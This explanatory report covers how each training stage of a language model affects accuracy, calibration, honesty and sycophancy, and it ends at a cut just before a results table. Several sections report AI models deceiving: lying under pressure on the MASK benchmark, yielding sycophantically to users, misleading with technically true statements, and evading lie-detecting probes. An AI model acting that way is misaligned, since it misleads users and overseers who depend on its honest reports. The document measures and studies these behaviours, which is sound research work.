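# How each training stage changes a language model's relationship to truth

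## The four training stages and three ways of relating to truth

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers usually train one in four stages. The first, pretraining, teaches it to predict ordinary text and produces a base model. The next three, supervised finetuning (SFT), preference optimisation and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), are together called post-training. They turn the base model into one that answers questions and carries out tasks.

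Every stage adjusts the same numerical parameters, but toward a different target: text that people have written, example answers, answers that raters prefer, or answers that pass a check. These targets overlap with truth to different degrees, and none matches it exactly, so a model can treat a doubtful fact one way after pretraining and another way after a few more weeks of training.

### From next-token prediction to a finished model

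A model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. *Learning from AI's Bullshit* (Landes, 2025) gives the example of the unfinished sentence "I knocked my pencil off of my". A model might put 50% on "desk", 10% on "table", 5% on "notebook" and close to 0% on "legislate". The program picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text.

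These probabilities come from pretraining. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published the data and intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the model) for a whole family of models, which makes the family a convenient example. Their main dataset holds about six trillion tokens from crawled sources, including academic PDFs. At each position in the text, the training procedure compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually comes next, then slightly adjusts the parameters so that this token would get a higher probability next time. The comparison doesn't depend on whether the sentence is true. The resulting base model continues documents, so when given a question, it may answer it or add more questions, as an exam paper would. Pretraining also takes most of the time, about 47 of 56 days for the larger Olmo 3 model.

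SFT keeps the next-token objective but changes the data to pairs of a prompt and an example response. Training raises the probability the model gives to each token of the response. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for working out which texts a model was trained on, describes the purpose of SFT as teaching the model to follow instructions and format its responses well. The SFT dataset for the earlier OLMo 2 models has about 939,000 prompts, which is tiny compared with the pretraining data. The resulting model answers questions in the style of the examples, including their confident tone.

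Preference optimisation starts with pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which a judge, either a person or another model, has marked the better one. Developers use these pairs in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a separate reward model to predict which answer a judge would pick, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs directly. Both methods teach the model to produce answers that the judge prefers, and the judge may prefer an answer because it is correct, or because it is clear, friendly or confident. This stage produces the polished assistant that most users know.

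RLVR replaces the judge with a program. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi et al., 2026) describes a loop that samples several responses to a prompt, scores each one, and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model that entered the stage. One of the paper's test problems is to find how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The program gives a score of 1 if the final answer is 117 and 0 otherwise. It doesn't check the working, so a lucky guess scores as high as a proof. After training, the model gets more checkable problems right, often by writing out long reasoning first.

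With all-or-nothing scoring, this stage also depends heavily on what the model could already do, at least occasionally, after earlier training. Clay and colleagues showed this with a toy task in which they rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation. A model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time learned to do so reliably, after some 40 training steps without progress. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned, because it almost never produced the quotation and so had nothing to learn from. With partial credit for near misses, models could learn behaviour that had been almost absent at the start.

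The order given here is typical, and the reasoning version of Olmo 3 follows it exactly, going from SFT to DPO to RLVR, but many models are trained differently. Ettinger and colleagues also trained an Olmo 3 variant by applying RLVR directly to the base model. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 went through SFT, reinforcement learning, another round of SFT on the best outputs of that reinforcement learning, and then reinforcement learning again. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes eight stages, with RLHF last, after the training in reasoning, coding and tool use. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a process of SFT and reinforcement learning, followed by training twelve specialist models with more of both and merging them into one.

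Developers sometimes repeat a stage to fix a problem in training. *Limite 1B* (2026) reports that long reinforcement learning became unstable at the high learning rate chosen, so the developers inserted short rounds of SFT to stabilize it and averaged the parameters from before and after. A survey, *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), lists such interleaving as a standard pattern.

The border between pretraining and post-training is also blurred. After the main pretraining run, Ettinger and colleagues trained on another 100 billion tokens that deliberately included instructions and written-out reasoning, a step they call midtraining. Their "base" model has therefore already seen the kind of text that SFT supplies. What a stage rewarded, and on which data, is a better guide to its effect on a model than its name or its place in the sequence.

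### Accuracy, truthfulness, honesty and calibration

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. Truthfulness is the extent to which its statements are true, and honesty is the extent to which they match what the model internally represents as true. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. For example, when a calibrated model gives answers at 70% confidence, 70% of them are right. Confidence here means the probability a model gives its answer, which can be read from the token probabilities, the agreement between repeated samples, or the number or phrase the model uses to express confidence in the answer itself.

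Suppose a user asks a model a hundred questions about the dates of battles. The model gives a date for fifty and answers "I don't know" to the rest. All fifty dates are correct, and the model states 60% confidence in each. For five of the fifty, its internal activations favour a different date, and it gives the correct one only because the user mentioned it.

This model's accuracy is 50%. Every date it asserts is true, so it is fully truthful about dates. It is poorly calibrated, since it states 60% confidence and is right every time. In five cases it is dishonest, although what it told the user was correct. People worry at least as often about the opposite combination, a model that is honest but untruthful because it has absorbed a popular misconception and repeats it. Better data might correct the misconception, but it wouldn't fix a model that represents the right date and states another.

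### What would change the answer?

These four properties describe how good a model's answers are. Asking what would change an answer helps describe what drives it.

Suppose a user gives a model a local history pamphlet that lists 1932 as the year a bridge opened, then asks when the bridge opened. An experimenter can vary the evidence by changing the date in the pamphlet to 1934, or vary the listener by leaving the pamphlet alone and having the user add, "I'm fairly sure it was 1930."

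A truth-tracking model changes its answer when the evidence changes, but not when only the listener's opinion does. It gives the pamphlet's date of 1934 and ignores the remark about 1930. If the user mentions a dated photograph of the opening, the model should take that evidence into account. Whether a model should change its answer after a user objects therefore depends on what the objection contained.

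An approval-seeking model changes its answer based on what the listener or rater will probably like. The best-known form is sycophancy, such as changing its answer to 1930 to please or agree with the user. A model can also seek the approval of the raters from its training. If they liked confident prose, it can drop a "probably" to please them even after training has ended.

Indifference to truth means that what a model claims has little connection with what it represents as true. The model may represent the correct year, 1932, and still output whichever year makes the sentence read smoothly. This pattern is harder to establish than the other two because the experimenter needs an independent estimate of what the model represents, in addition to varying the prompt. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) proposes the Bullshit Index to measure this indifference.

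The categories overlap. A model that represents 1932 as true but answers 1930 because the user said so is seeking approval, and it is also indifferent to the truth because its own belief didn't affect its answer. *Machine Bullshit* therefore counts sycophancy as one form of indifference.

They can also occur separately. A model may invent a book title in the middle of a long answer without seeking anyone's approval. And an approval-seeking model will look like a truth-tracking one as long as its raters check every fact. This case is difficult for developers because ordinary accuracy tests will not reveal it.

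### Lying, bullshit and the argument about ChatGPT

The idea of indifference to truth comes from philosophy. Frankfurt's *On Bullshit* distinguishes the bullshitter from the liar. A liar has to think he knows the truth, because he designs his falsehood to lead people away from it. A bullshitter doesn't much care whether his statements are true or false, and he conceals that he isn't trying to describe reality.

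Frankfurt's main illustration is an anecdote about Wittgenstein. Fania Pascal, who was ill, told him she felt like a dog that had been run over. He objected that she did not know how such a dog feels. As Frankfurt reads the story, her fault was that she did not try to describe her feeling accurately, whether or not her description happened to fit. She was not lying, since she did feel bad.

The distinction matters in practice. Landes imagines a friend who always claims to have slept less than he did. If this friend reports three hours, a listener who knows the habit can infer that he slept more than three, but the listener can infer nothing from a friend who makes numbers up. Similarly, if a model's statements depart from its internal representations in a regular way, someone who knows the pattern can correct for it. Statements that have no connection with those representations can only be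 checked against the world.

In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Hicks, Humphries and Slater applied Frankfurt's idea to language models. Whether or not ChatGPT has intentions, they argue, it is indifferent to the truth of its output. If it has no intentions, it does not intend to convey truths. If it does have them, they come from its design, and its designers built it to produce convincing, humanlike text rather than accurate text. It may still be right more often than chance because true sentences are often likely ones, but a good human bullshitter may be too. The paper calls speech produced with this indifference "soft" bullshit and argues that ChatGPT produces at least that. It reserves "hard" bullshit for cases where the speaker intends to mislead the audience about what they are doing.

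The most common reply is that the concept of bullshit presupposes an agent with beliefs. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* argues that calling a non-agent indifferent is a category mistake, like calling a mathematical function indifferent to its output. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) concludes that the charge "doesn't stick" in Frankfurt's exact sense, though a broader definition could make it stick. By contrast, *Machine Bullshit* treats AI systems as agents capable of bullshit in the full sense.

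Wyatt's *Output first* describes a different objection, from Gunkel and Coghlan. They argue that models tuned for correctness appear to track truth, so it is misleading to call them wholly indifferent to it. They would rather judge the outputs, only some of which are bullshit.

Their objection matters most for a comparison of training stages. Hicks, Humphries and Slater base their case on the designers' aims, and they mostly have next-token prediction in mind. That premise is much weaker for a model whose latest training scored its answers against a key. Their argument also shares a problem with the category-mistake reply. If every language model is indifferent to truth by design, or if none can be because none is an agent, then every checkpoint gets the same verdict. Yet how closely a model's claims follow its internal representations can rise or fall during training, whether or not the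 model is an agent.

*The Polite Liar* (2025) treats bullshit as a way of producing statements that rewards appearing convincing regardless of accuracy, and allows for "bullshit without bullshitter." Similarly, this report uses truth-tracking, approval-seeking and indifference to describe patterns of behaviour, and a model's "belief" to mean whatever its activations represent as true. These terms apply whether or not the model has intentions or cares about anything.

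### The 60/40 case

All four stages can be tested with the same kind of question, one with two candidate answers, A and B, where the evidence available to the model favours A. Over many such questions, A is right 60% of the time and B 40%. For example, most sources might date a village church to the 1820s, while a respectable minority date it to the 1840s.

A model can respond to such a question in several ways. It can state A flatly, state A and add that it is about 60% sure, give A in six out of ten conversations and B in the other four, decline to answer, or agree with the user if the user has hinted at B. A truth-tracking model with good calibration gives A at 60% confidence and changes its answer or confidence only if it gets new evidence. An approval-seeking model gives whatever answer and level of confidence this listener or rater would like. The user can learn little about the evidence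 from an indifferent model's tone or its choice between A and B.

The 60/40 split is useful because it separates choosing an answer from reporting how sure one is. A is the better answer, but it is wrong often enough that stating it with certainty is a serious misstatement. At 99 to 1, stating A with certainty would be almost calibrated, and at 50/50 neither answer would be better. A test of accuracy alone would not detect the misstatement, since a model that states A as fact gets the same score as one that states A with 60% confidence.

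The question for each stage is therefore which answer the objective favours, and at what confidence. That depends partly on what the objective can capture about the church. Pretraining captures how often writers give each date. SFT captures the date in the example answer and how firmly its author stated it. Preference optimisation captures which reply the judge preferred. RLVR captures whether the date matches the key but, in its plain right-or-wrong form, not how sure the model was.

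## Measuring calibration, truthful answers and internal belief

To test a model on thousands of questions, an evaluator would normally start with calibration, which requires only the model's answers, its confidence in each and an answer key. Honesty is harder to measure because it also requires an estimate of what the model believes. A bad model can score well on either measure, though for different reasons.

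### Three sources of confidence

A model's confidence can be measured from its token probabilities. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) divide the probability of the chosen answer by the total probability of all permitted answers. If a model puts 30% on "A", 20% on "B" and the rest on words that aren't answers, its confidence in A is 60%. For open questions, they let the model write an answer, ask it whether that answer is correct, and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" in the same way.

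An evaluator can also estimate confidence from agreement between samples, which doesn't require access to the model's probabilities. The evaluator asks the same question ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. If seven answers give the 1820s, the estimated confidence in that date is 70%. The third source of confidence estimates is the confidence the model states.

Different measures of a model's confidence can disagree about the same question. A model can assign answer A a probability of 60%, give A in six samples out of ten, and still write that it is 95% sure. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared stated confidence with sampling agreement and with a probe of internal activations in five small Qwen2.5 models. The correlation between stated confidence and the other two measures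 was only about 0.09.

Stated confidence also depends on how the evaluator asks for it. Ghosh and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, to pick one of five labels such as "mostly guessing", and to choose between answering and passing when a wrong answer would lose points. The correlations between these formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. The models gave a rating of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 replies, but passed on 27% of those same questions when a wrong answer would lose points.

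Token probabilities depend on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each model's answer fixed and measured its probability after different prompts. Average token confidence was 15% after a bare question and 73% after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Changing the prompt also changed how the answers ranked by token confidence. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, this changed whether token or stated confidence was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

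Sampling agreement has a different weakness, because a model can make the same mistake in every sample. On 50 difficult science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.31 between agreement and correctness, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for the yes-or-no method. Fifty questions are too few to rank the three methods reliably. A calibration score therefore means little without the source of the confidence and the exact prompt.

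### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy in groups. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

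Suppose a model answers ten questions from the 60/40 case. It picks A each time, states 90% confidence, and gets six right. All ten answers fall into one bin, and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer and its outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so it needs no bins. The six right answers each contribute (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and the four wrong ones each contribute (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so the score is (0.06 + 3.24) ÷ 10 = 0.33. If the model had stated 60%, the contributions would have been 0.16 and 0.36, for a score of 0.24.

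When six answers in ten are right and the model states the same confidence *c* for all of them, its Brier score is 0.24 + (*c* − 0.6)². The score is lowest, at 0.24, when the model states 60%, and it rises to 0.40 when the model states 100%. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets the lowest score by reporting the actual odds.

ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Ghosh and colleagues got an ECE of 0.050 for their internal probe with fifteen bins and 0.034 with ten, on the same answers. Some evaluators use bins of equal width, while others, including Xie and colleagues, put an equal number of answers in each bin. Small differences between published ECE values may therefore reflect only differences in binning.

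### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A model that answers six of ten questions correctly and states 60% confidence on each has an ECE of zero, but its stated confidence doesn't help a user find the four wrong answers. The same is true for any set of questions if the model always states its overall accuracy.

The usual measure of this missing ability is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A score of 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than assigning confidence at random.

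Here are four ways of attaching confidence to ten answers of which six are right:

| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% on five (four right), 40% on five (two right) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 40% on the first five, 20% on the others | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.71 |

The last row halves the confidence values from the row above. The ranking stays the same, so AUROC doesn't change, but calibration is poor. Real models show this combination too. Xie and colleagues report that Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, correctly answered 53% of the trivia questions in TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.78 and an ECE of 0.41.

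The Brier score reflects both properties because it equals calibration error minus resolution, plus a term for how uncertain the outcomes are overall. Resolution measures how far accuracy differs between the high-confidence and low-confidence groups. In the third row of the table, calibration error is zero, resolution is 0.04 and the uncertainty term is 0.24, so the Brier score is 0.20.

Ghosh and colleagues used this split on 842 questions for which they had all three kinds of confidence. Stated confidence had the lowest ECE (0.033, against 0.068 for sampling agreement). But it had only half the resolution of sampling agreement and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). After recalibration, stated confidence was mostly close to the overall accuracy of 28%. An evaluator who looked only at ECE would have picked the least informative of the three. For this reason, *CALIBER* (2026), which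 studies confidence before and after reasoning, reports ECE, Brier score and AUROC together.

AUROC can also make a model look better than it is. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) simulated a confidence score based only on how hard each question was, ignoring the answer. The score had perfect ECE, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83, yet it would give the 1820s and the 1840s the same confidence as dates for the church. Mixing easy and hard questions produces a high AUROC even if the model can't recognise its own mistakes. If every question is 60/40, a model with no further evidence can't get an AUROC above 0.5.

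### Accuracy, errors and abstentions

Calibration scores usually cover only the questions that a model answers. To judge how truthful it is as a whole, the evaluator also needs to count the times it declines. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes a set of short factual questions with three possible grades: correct, incorrect and not attempted. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives the results for two of the company's models, from which the last column follows:

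| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate, but it makes almost three times as many false statements. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of how much models know about a range of subjects, found that Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave accurate descriptions of 38.80% of subjects. But Llama declined more often and gave false descriptions of only 30.00%, compared with 58.67% for Gemma.

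*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that a test that counts only correct answers rewards guessing. In the 60/40 case, answering A earns 0.6 points on average, and even the worse answer, B, earns 0.4, while declining earns none.

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) subtracts wrong answers from right ones in an index that runs from −100 to 100, with zero points for declining. Always answering A would score 60 − 40 = 20 and always answering B would score −20, so answering raises a model's expected score only when it is more likely right than wrong. By the same formula, gpt-5-thinking-mini's results in the table come to −4 and o4-mini's to −51. A model that declined every question would score 0 and beat both, as would a model that answered everything and got half of it right. Those two models have the same index score, so the three separate rates are needed to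 distinguish them.

### Honesty under pressure

None of these scores measures whether a model's statements match its beliefs. A model that has learned more facts will do better on all the tests of truthfulness, whether or not it has become more likely to say what it believes.

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measure honesty separately from accuracy. Each of their roughly 1,500 examples concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). To find the model's belief, they ask about the proposition three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if it is a yes-or-no question. A separate pressure prompt gives the model a reason to state something false, for example by asking it to draft a press statement for a client who would prefer a different figure. A second model then extracts the answer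 from each reply.

The model has lied if its answer under pressure contradicts its neutral answer, and it is inaccurate if its neutral answer contradicts the facts. Ren and colleagues also kept new evidence out of the pressure prompts, since a claim about new research could change the model's belief itself.

Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Lie rates ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2, though these individual results are for models from 2024 and early 2025 and are now mainly of historical interest.

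MASK's honesty score is one minus the share of lies, so a model that evaded every question would get a perfect score. No model in the study was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. The remaining non-lies were evasions and missing beliefs, which, like abstentions, should have their own column in a results table.

The benchmark also works best on settled facts. If a model answers a neutral question with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, three independent answers will all agree only 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³). MASK would usually record such a model as having no belief, even if the evidence supports a 60/40 split. MASK also infers belief only from what the model says. If training has taught the model to give a popular but false answer in every setting, MASK will treat that answer as its belief.

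### Reading belief from activations

A probe uses the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token, instead of its answers. One of the simplest kinds is the difference-in-means probe. The researcher runs statements known to be true or false through the model and records the activations at the last token of each statement in one chosen layer. Subtracting the average for the false statements from the average for the true ones gives a truth direction. To classify a new statement, the researcher measures how far its activations lie along that direction and checks which side of the midpoint between the two averages they fall on.

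In an example with two numbers per statement, if true statements average (3, 1) and false ones (1, 1), the direction is (2, 0) and the midpoint is (2, 1). A new statement at (2.5, 4) lies on the true side because its first number is above 2. The second number has no effect because its average was the same for true and false training statements. Other linear probes use logistic regression, which fits the weights to the labels and produces a probability.

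The probe learns any feature that separates the two groups of examples, and truth may not be the only one. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt an earlier probe, a small neural network rather than a linear one, on LLaMA 30b. It read the model's last layer and classified 83% of scientific statements correctly. When they negated the statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 41%, worse than a coin toss. Training the probe on the original statements and on negated sentences about companies raised it to only 53%.

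They argue that better data can't fully solve the problem. Researchers can train a probe only on statements that they can label with confidence, and those statements tend to have other things in common. A probe might detect "true and commonly believed" or "true or asserted in textbooks" instead of truth, and still score very well on statements like these. They also tested a method that uses no labels and searches for a pattern that treats a statement and its negation as opposites. It did no better, and mostly learned which sentences contained a negation.

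Their other objection would apply even to an accurate probe. Suppose an investor's uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The investor can forecast well by reversing the uncle's predictions, but the uncle neither believes these forecasts nor trades on them. Likewise, a probe can find information in a model's activations that the model never uses. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore adopt two more conditions for a pattern to count as a belief, besides carrying information about truth: the model must use the pattern, and the pattern must be capable of being wrong. A probe's output of 60% also isn't necessarily the model's own confidence, because the procedure that trained the probe penalised only the probe for bad probabilities.

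von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested the first objection on published probes. In one of their tests, the model is asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets. One reply is "(13)", which is true but breaks the formatting instruction, and the other is "[11]", which is false but obeys it. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes tended to rank the false, obedient replies above the true ones, with AUROCs between 0.03 and 0.39. The exception gave inverted scores elsewhere. These probes had apparently learned to recognise compliance, which usually goes along with truth in a model trained to be honest.

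The same study built a better probe by adding examples in which the instructions demanded a false answer, so that the true answer and the compliant answer differed. The new probe scored a perfect 1 on the formatting test and 0.976 on a harder one, in which true and false answers both complied with an instruction to play a character such as a flat-earther. This is good evidence that the earlier failures came from the probe's training data. It doesn't prove that the new probe detects truth, and the researchers expect other confusions to remain.

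Two further limits matter when comparing training stages. According to *Did you lie?*, detectors based on activations or token probabilities perform much worse on models that learned to lie in training than on models prompted to lie. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, shows that models can mislead with statements that aren't false, which truth probes can miss.

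### The Bullshit Index

Given an estimate of belief, the next step is to see how closely a model's claims follow it over many statements. The Bullshit Index from *Machine Bullshit* does this with two numbers per statement: the model's belief *p*, between 0 and 1, that the statement is true, and its claim *y*, which is 1 if it says the statement is true and 0 if it says it is false. The index is one minus the absolute correlation between them:

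Bullshit Index = 1 − |*r*(*p*, *y*)|

Take four statements that a model believes to degrees of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Model | Claims, in that order | Correlation | Bullshit Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | true, true, false, false | +0.99 | 0.01 |
| Consistent liar | false, false, true, true | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| Indifferent | true, false, false, true | 0 | 1 |

A model that consistently lies scores as low as a sincere one because its claims depend just as closely on its beliefs. This fits Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshit, but a low index indicates sincerity only when the correlation between beliefs and claims is positive, so the sign has to be reported with the index.

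The index is also undefined if a model claims that everything is true, because the correlation can't be calculated when the claims don't vary. An evaluator may well meet this case. For example, a sales assistant that praised every product regardless of the facts would clearly be bullshitting, but its index would be undefined. The model's beliefs have to vary too, so a test set can't consist only of questions on which the model is split 60/40.

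Any error in the estimate of belief also affects the index. *Machine Bullshit* takes *p* from token probabilities in a multiple-choice version of the question, and Kim and Kang's results show how much such probabilities can change with the prompt. When the index rises after a stage of training, as *Machine Bullshit* found for RLHF, the evaluator should check that the multiple-choice answers still measure the same thing.

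### Varying the facts and the user's opinion

The index shows that a model's claims no longer depend on its beliefs, but doesn't identify what drives them instead. To find out, the evaluator has to vary the evidence and the user's opinion separately, as in the bridge example. *BeliefScope* (Guo and Cui, 2026) does this with four versions of each scenario: neither new evidence nor pressure, evidence only, pressure only, and both. The effect of evidence is the change it produces, averaged over the cases with and without pressure. The effect of pressure is likewise averaged over the cases with and without evidence.

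A sycophancy test that doesn't also measure how a model responds to reliable evidence can make a stubborn model look good. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found that Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the same suggestion came from a source described as reliable, Opus 5 adopted it 27% of the time and Sonnet 5 98%. Half of these suggestions were correct and would have fixed a mistake. Opus 5 was less sycophantic, but it also missed most of the chances to improve its answers.

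The pressure must carry no evidence, which is difficult because a user's opinion is itself weak evidence. *Pander Score* (2026) drops any prompts that contain new facts. *BASIL* (2025) also tests the same opinion when an unnamed third person holds it, and counts only the extra movement caused by the user. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) makes the reverse comparison, keeping the evidence in a reference note the same but presenting it as coming from the user. All four models tested then corrected fewer of their mistakes, with Llama-3.1-8B falling from 61% to 54%. The models were therefore responding to who presented the evidence as well as to what it contained.

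An experiment can show clearly that pressure from a user changes a model's answers without showing why. Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would, and the user's mistaken belief influenced the answers about equally in both cases. They conclude that models give a user's claim too much weight as evidence, rather than trying to please anyone present. But if training rewarded agreement, a model might keep agreeing even when the user won't see the answer, so the result is stronger evidence against deliberate flattery than against a learned habit of seeking approval.

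The response format also affects the results. Guo and Cui found that evidence moved Qwen3-8B more than pressure did when they asked it to support or oppose a proposition, but pressure moved it more when they asked it to recommend an action. Telling Gemma3-12B to resist pressure moved its probabilities away from what the user wanted, which an evaluator can mistake for independence if they record only how often the model gives in.

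For the 60/40 case, the evidence could be a building account from 1843, which supports B, and the pressure could be a user's remark, "I've always thought it was the 1840s." The invented figures below show the probability each kind of model would state for B, along with the effects calculated by Guo and Cui's method.

| Relationship to truth | Neither | Account only | Remark only | Both | Effect of evidence | Effect of opinion |
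|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-tracking | 40% | 75% | 40% | 75% | +35 points | 0 |
| Approval-seeking | 40% | 45% | 80% | 85% | +5 points | +40 points |
| Indifferent | 55% | 50% | 50% | 55% | 0 | 0 |

A stubborn model that stated 40% every time would also show two zeros. The evaluator again needs the estimate of internal belief to distinguish it from the indifferent model. If the building account raises the model's internal belief in B from 40% to 75% but its statements don't change, the model is indifferent to what it represents as true. If its internal belief also stays at 40%, the model hasn't taken in the evidence, and its statements may still be an honest report of what it believes.

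## Comparing checkpoints from the same model family

An evaluator can find out what a training stage did to a model by running the same test on the checkpoints from just before and just after it. Most developers publish only the finished model, sometimes with its base. The difference between the base and finished models reflects all of post-training, so an evaluator can't tell from it which stage was responsible.

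A few open projects also publish the checkpoints in between. Tülu 3 8B starts from Meta's base model Llama 3.1 8B and has checkpoints after SFT, after DPO and after RLVR. OLMo 2 7B has checkpoints after the same three stages, plus its own base model. The older Zephyr 7B starts from the Mistral 7B base model and has checkpoints after SFT and after DPO, but no RLVR stage.

An evaluator must check which checkpoint each stage started from. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) explains that the developers of OLMo 3 first trained every model on the SFT data for the reasoning version. The ordinary chat version then received a second round of SFT on its own data. Anyone who compared the chat version's SFT checkpoint with the base model would be treating two rounds of SFT as one.

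### Running the same test on every checkpoint

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 checkpoints from five families while keeping almost everything else fixed. Every checkpoint gets the same multiple-choice questions, with the options in the same order and, when the prompt suggests a wrong answer, the same suggestion. The researchers use both a plain-text format and a chat format, end each prompt with "Answer:", and read the probability of each answer letter at that point.

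Even with identical prompts, the share of answers that change is a poor measure of influence, because it also depends on how much probability the model initially gave its first answer. Suppose a base model gives A a 60% probability and B 40%, and after post-training it gives A 95% and B 5%. A user then hints at B, which triples the odds of B in both models. The base model now gives B 67% and changes its answer, while the post-trained model gives B only 14% and keeps A. The post-trained model looks more independent, although the hint changed the odds by the same factor in both. Yao and colleagues therefore report how far a suggestion moves the odds as well as how often the answer changes, and compare suggestions on questions where the model's first answer had a similar lead.

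In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) solve the same problem by writing the model's first answer themselves, so all 741 of their checkpoints either keep or abandon the same answer.

Confidence also has to be measured the same way for each checkpoint, and at the same point in the response. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compared confidence before and after a model writes out its reasoning. The model trained with reinforcement learning was poorly calibrated before it reasoned, but its confidence afterwards was the best guide to which finished answers were reliable. An evaluator who measured confidence at only one of these points could conclude that the training had made it worse or better, depending on the point chosen.

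### Chat templates, answer length, abstention and data

A chat template is the set of markers and role labels that separates the user's messages from the model's. Post-trained models normally receive their prompts in a template and base models don't, so comparing them directly changes the prompt as well as the model. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the two effects by testing six instruction-tuned models with and without their templates. On the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, average ECE was 0.06 for the base models, 0.19 for the tuned models without a template and 0.22 with one. On average, most of the loss of calibration therefore came from the changed parameters, but the proportions varied by model, and the template accounted for about half of the loss in Llama 3.1 8B.

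The template also marks who gave an answer. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues attributed answers to the models instead of the user, the models' confidence in those answers rose by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the measure of confidence. A fair test therefore has to keep the answer in the same role.

Answer length can affect measured confidence when an evaluator averages token probabilities over a whole answer. Suppose a name takes three tokens and the model gives each of them 97%. If the model writes only the name, the geometric mean is 97%. If it puts the name in an eleven-token sentence and gives the other eight tokens 80% each, the geometric mean falls to 84%. The model gives the name the same probability in both cases, but the average falls because there are several natural ways to word the rest of the sentence.

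If training teaches a model to decline its hardest questions, its accuracy and calibration on the rest may improve even if it has learned no new facts, because the remaining questions are easier. Base models can also fail to answer for reasons unrelated to doubt. In tests by Yao and colleagues, the Mistral base model wrote no answer letter for up to a tenth of the prompts on some datasets. Evaluators should count how often each checkpoint declines and compare confidence on the questions that both checkpoints answered.

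Finally, each stage changes the data as well as the objective, so a comparison of released checkpoints measures their combined effect. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that OLMo 3 7B agreed with users' mistaken claims more than twice as often after DPO. The DPO data had two main parts. In one, a large model wrote all the preferred answers and a much smaller one wrote all the rejected answers. In the other, a GPT model judged the answers. With the same objective and starting checkpoint, training on the second part alone produced less sycophancy than training on the first alone.

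### Confident errors along the Tülu 3 sequence

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, applied this kind of comparison to 22,267 factual questions. Of these, 12,509 come from PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, and the rest from TriviaQA. Each checkpoint wrote its most likely answer. The researchers took the geometric mean of the token probabilities as its confidence and counted the answers that reached 95%. These are their results for Tülu 3, with the third column of figures calculated from the first two:

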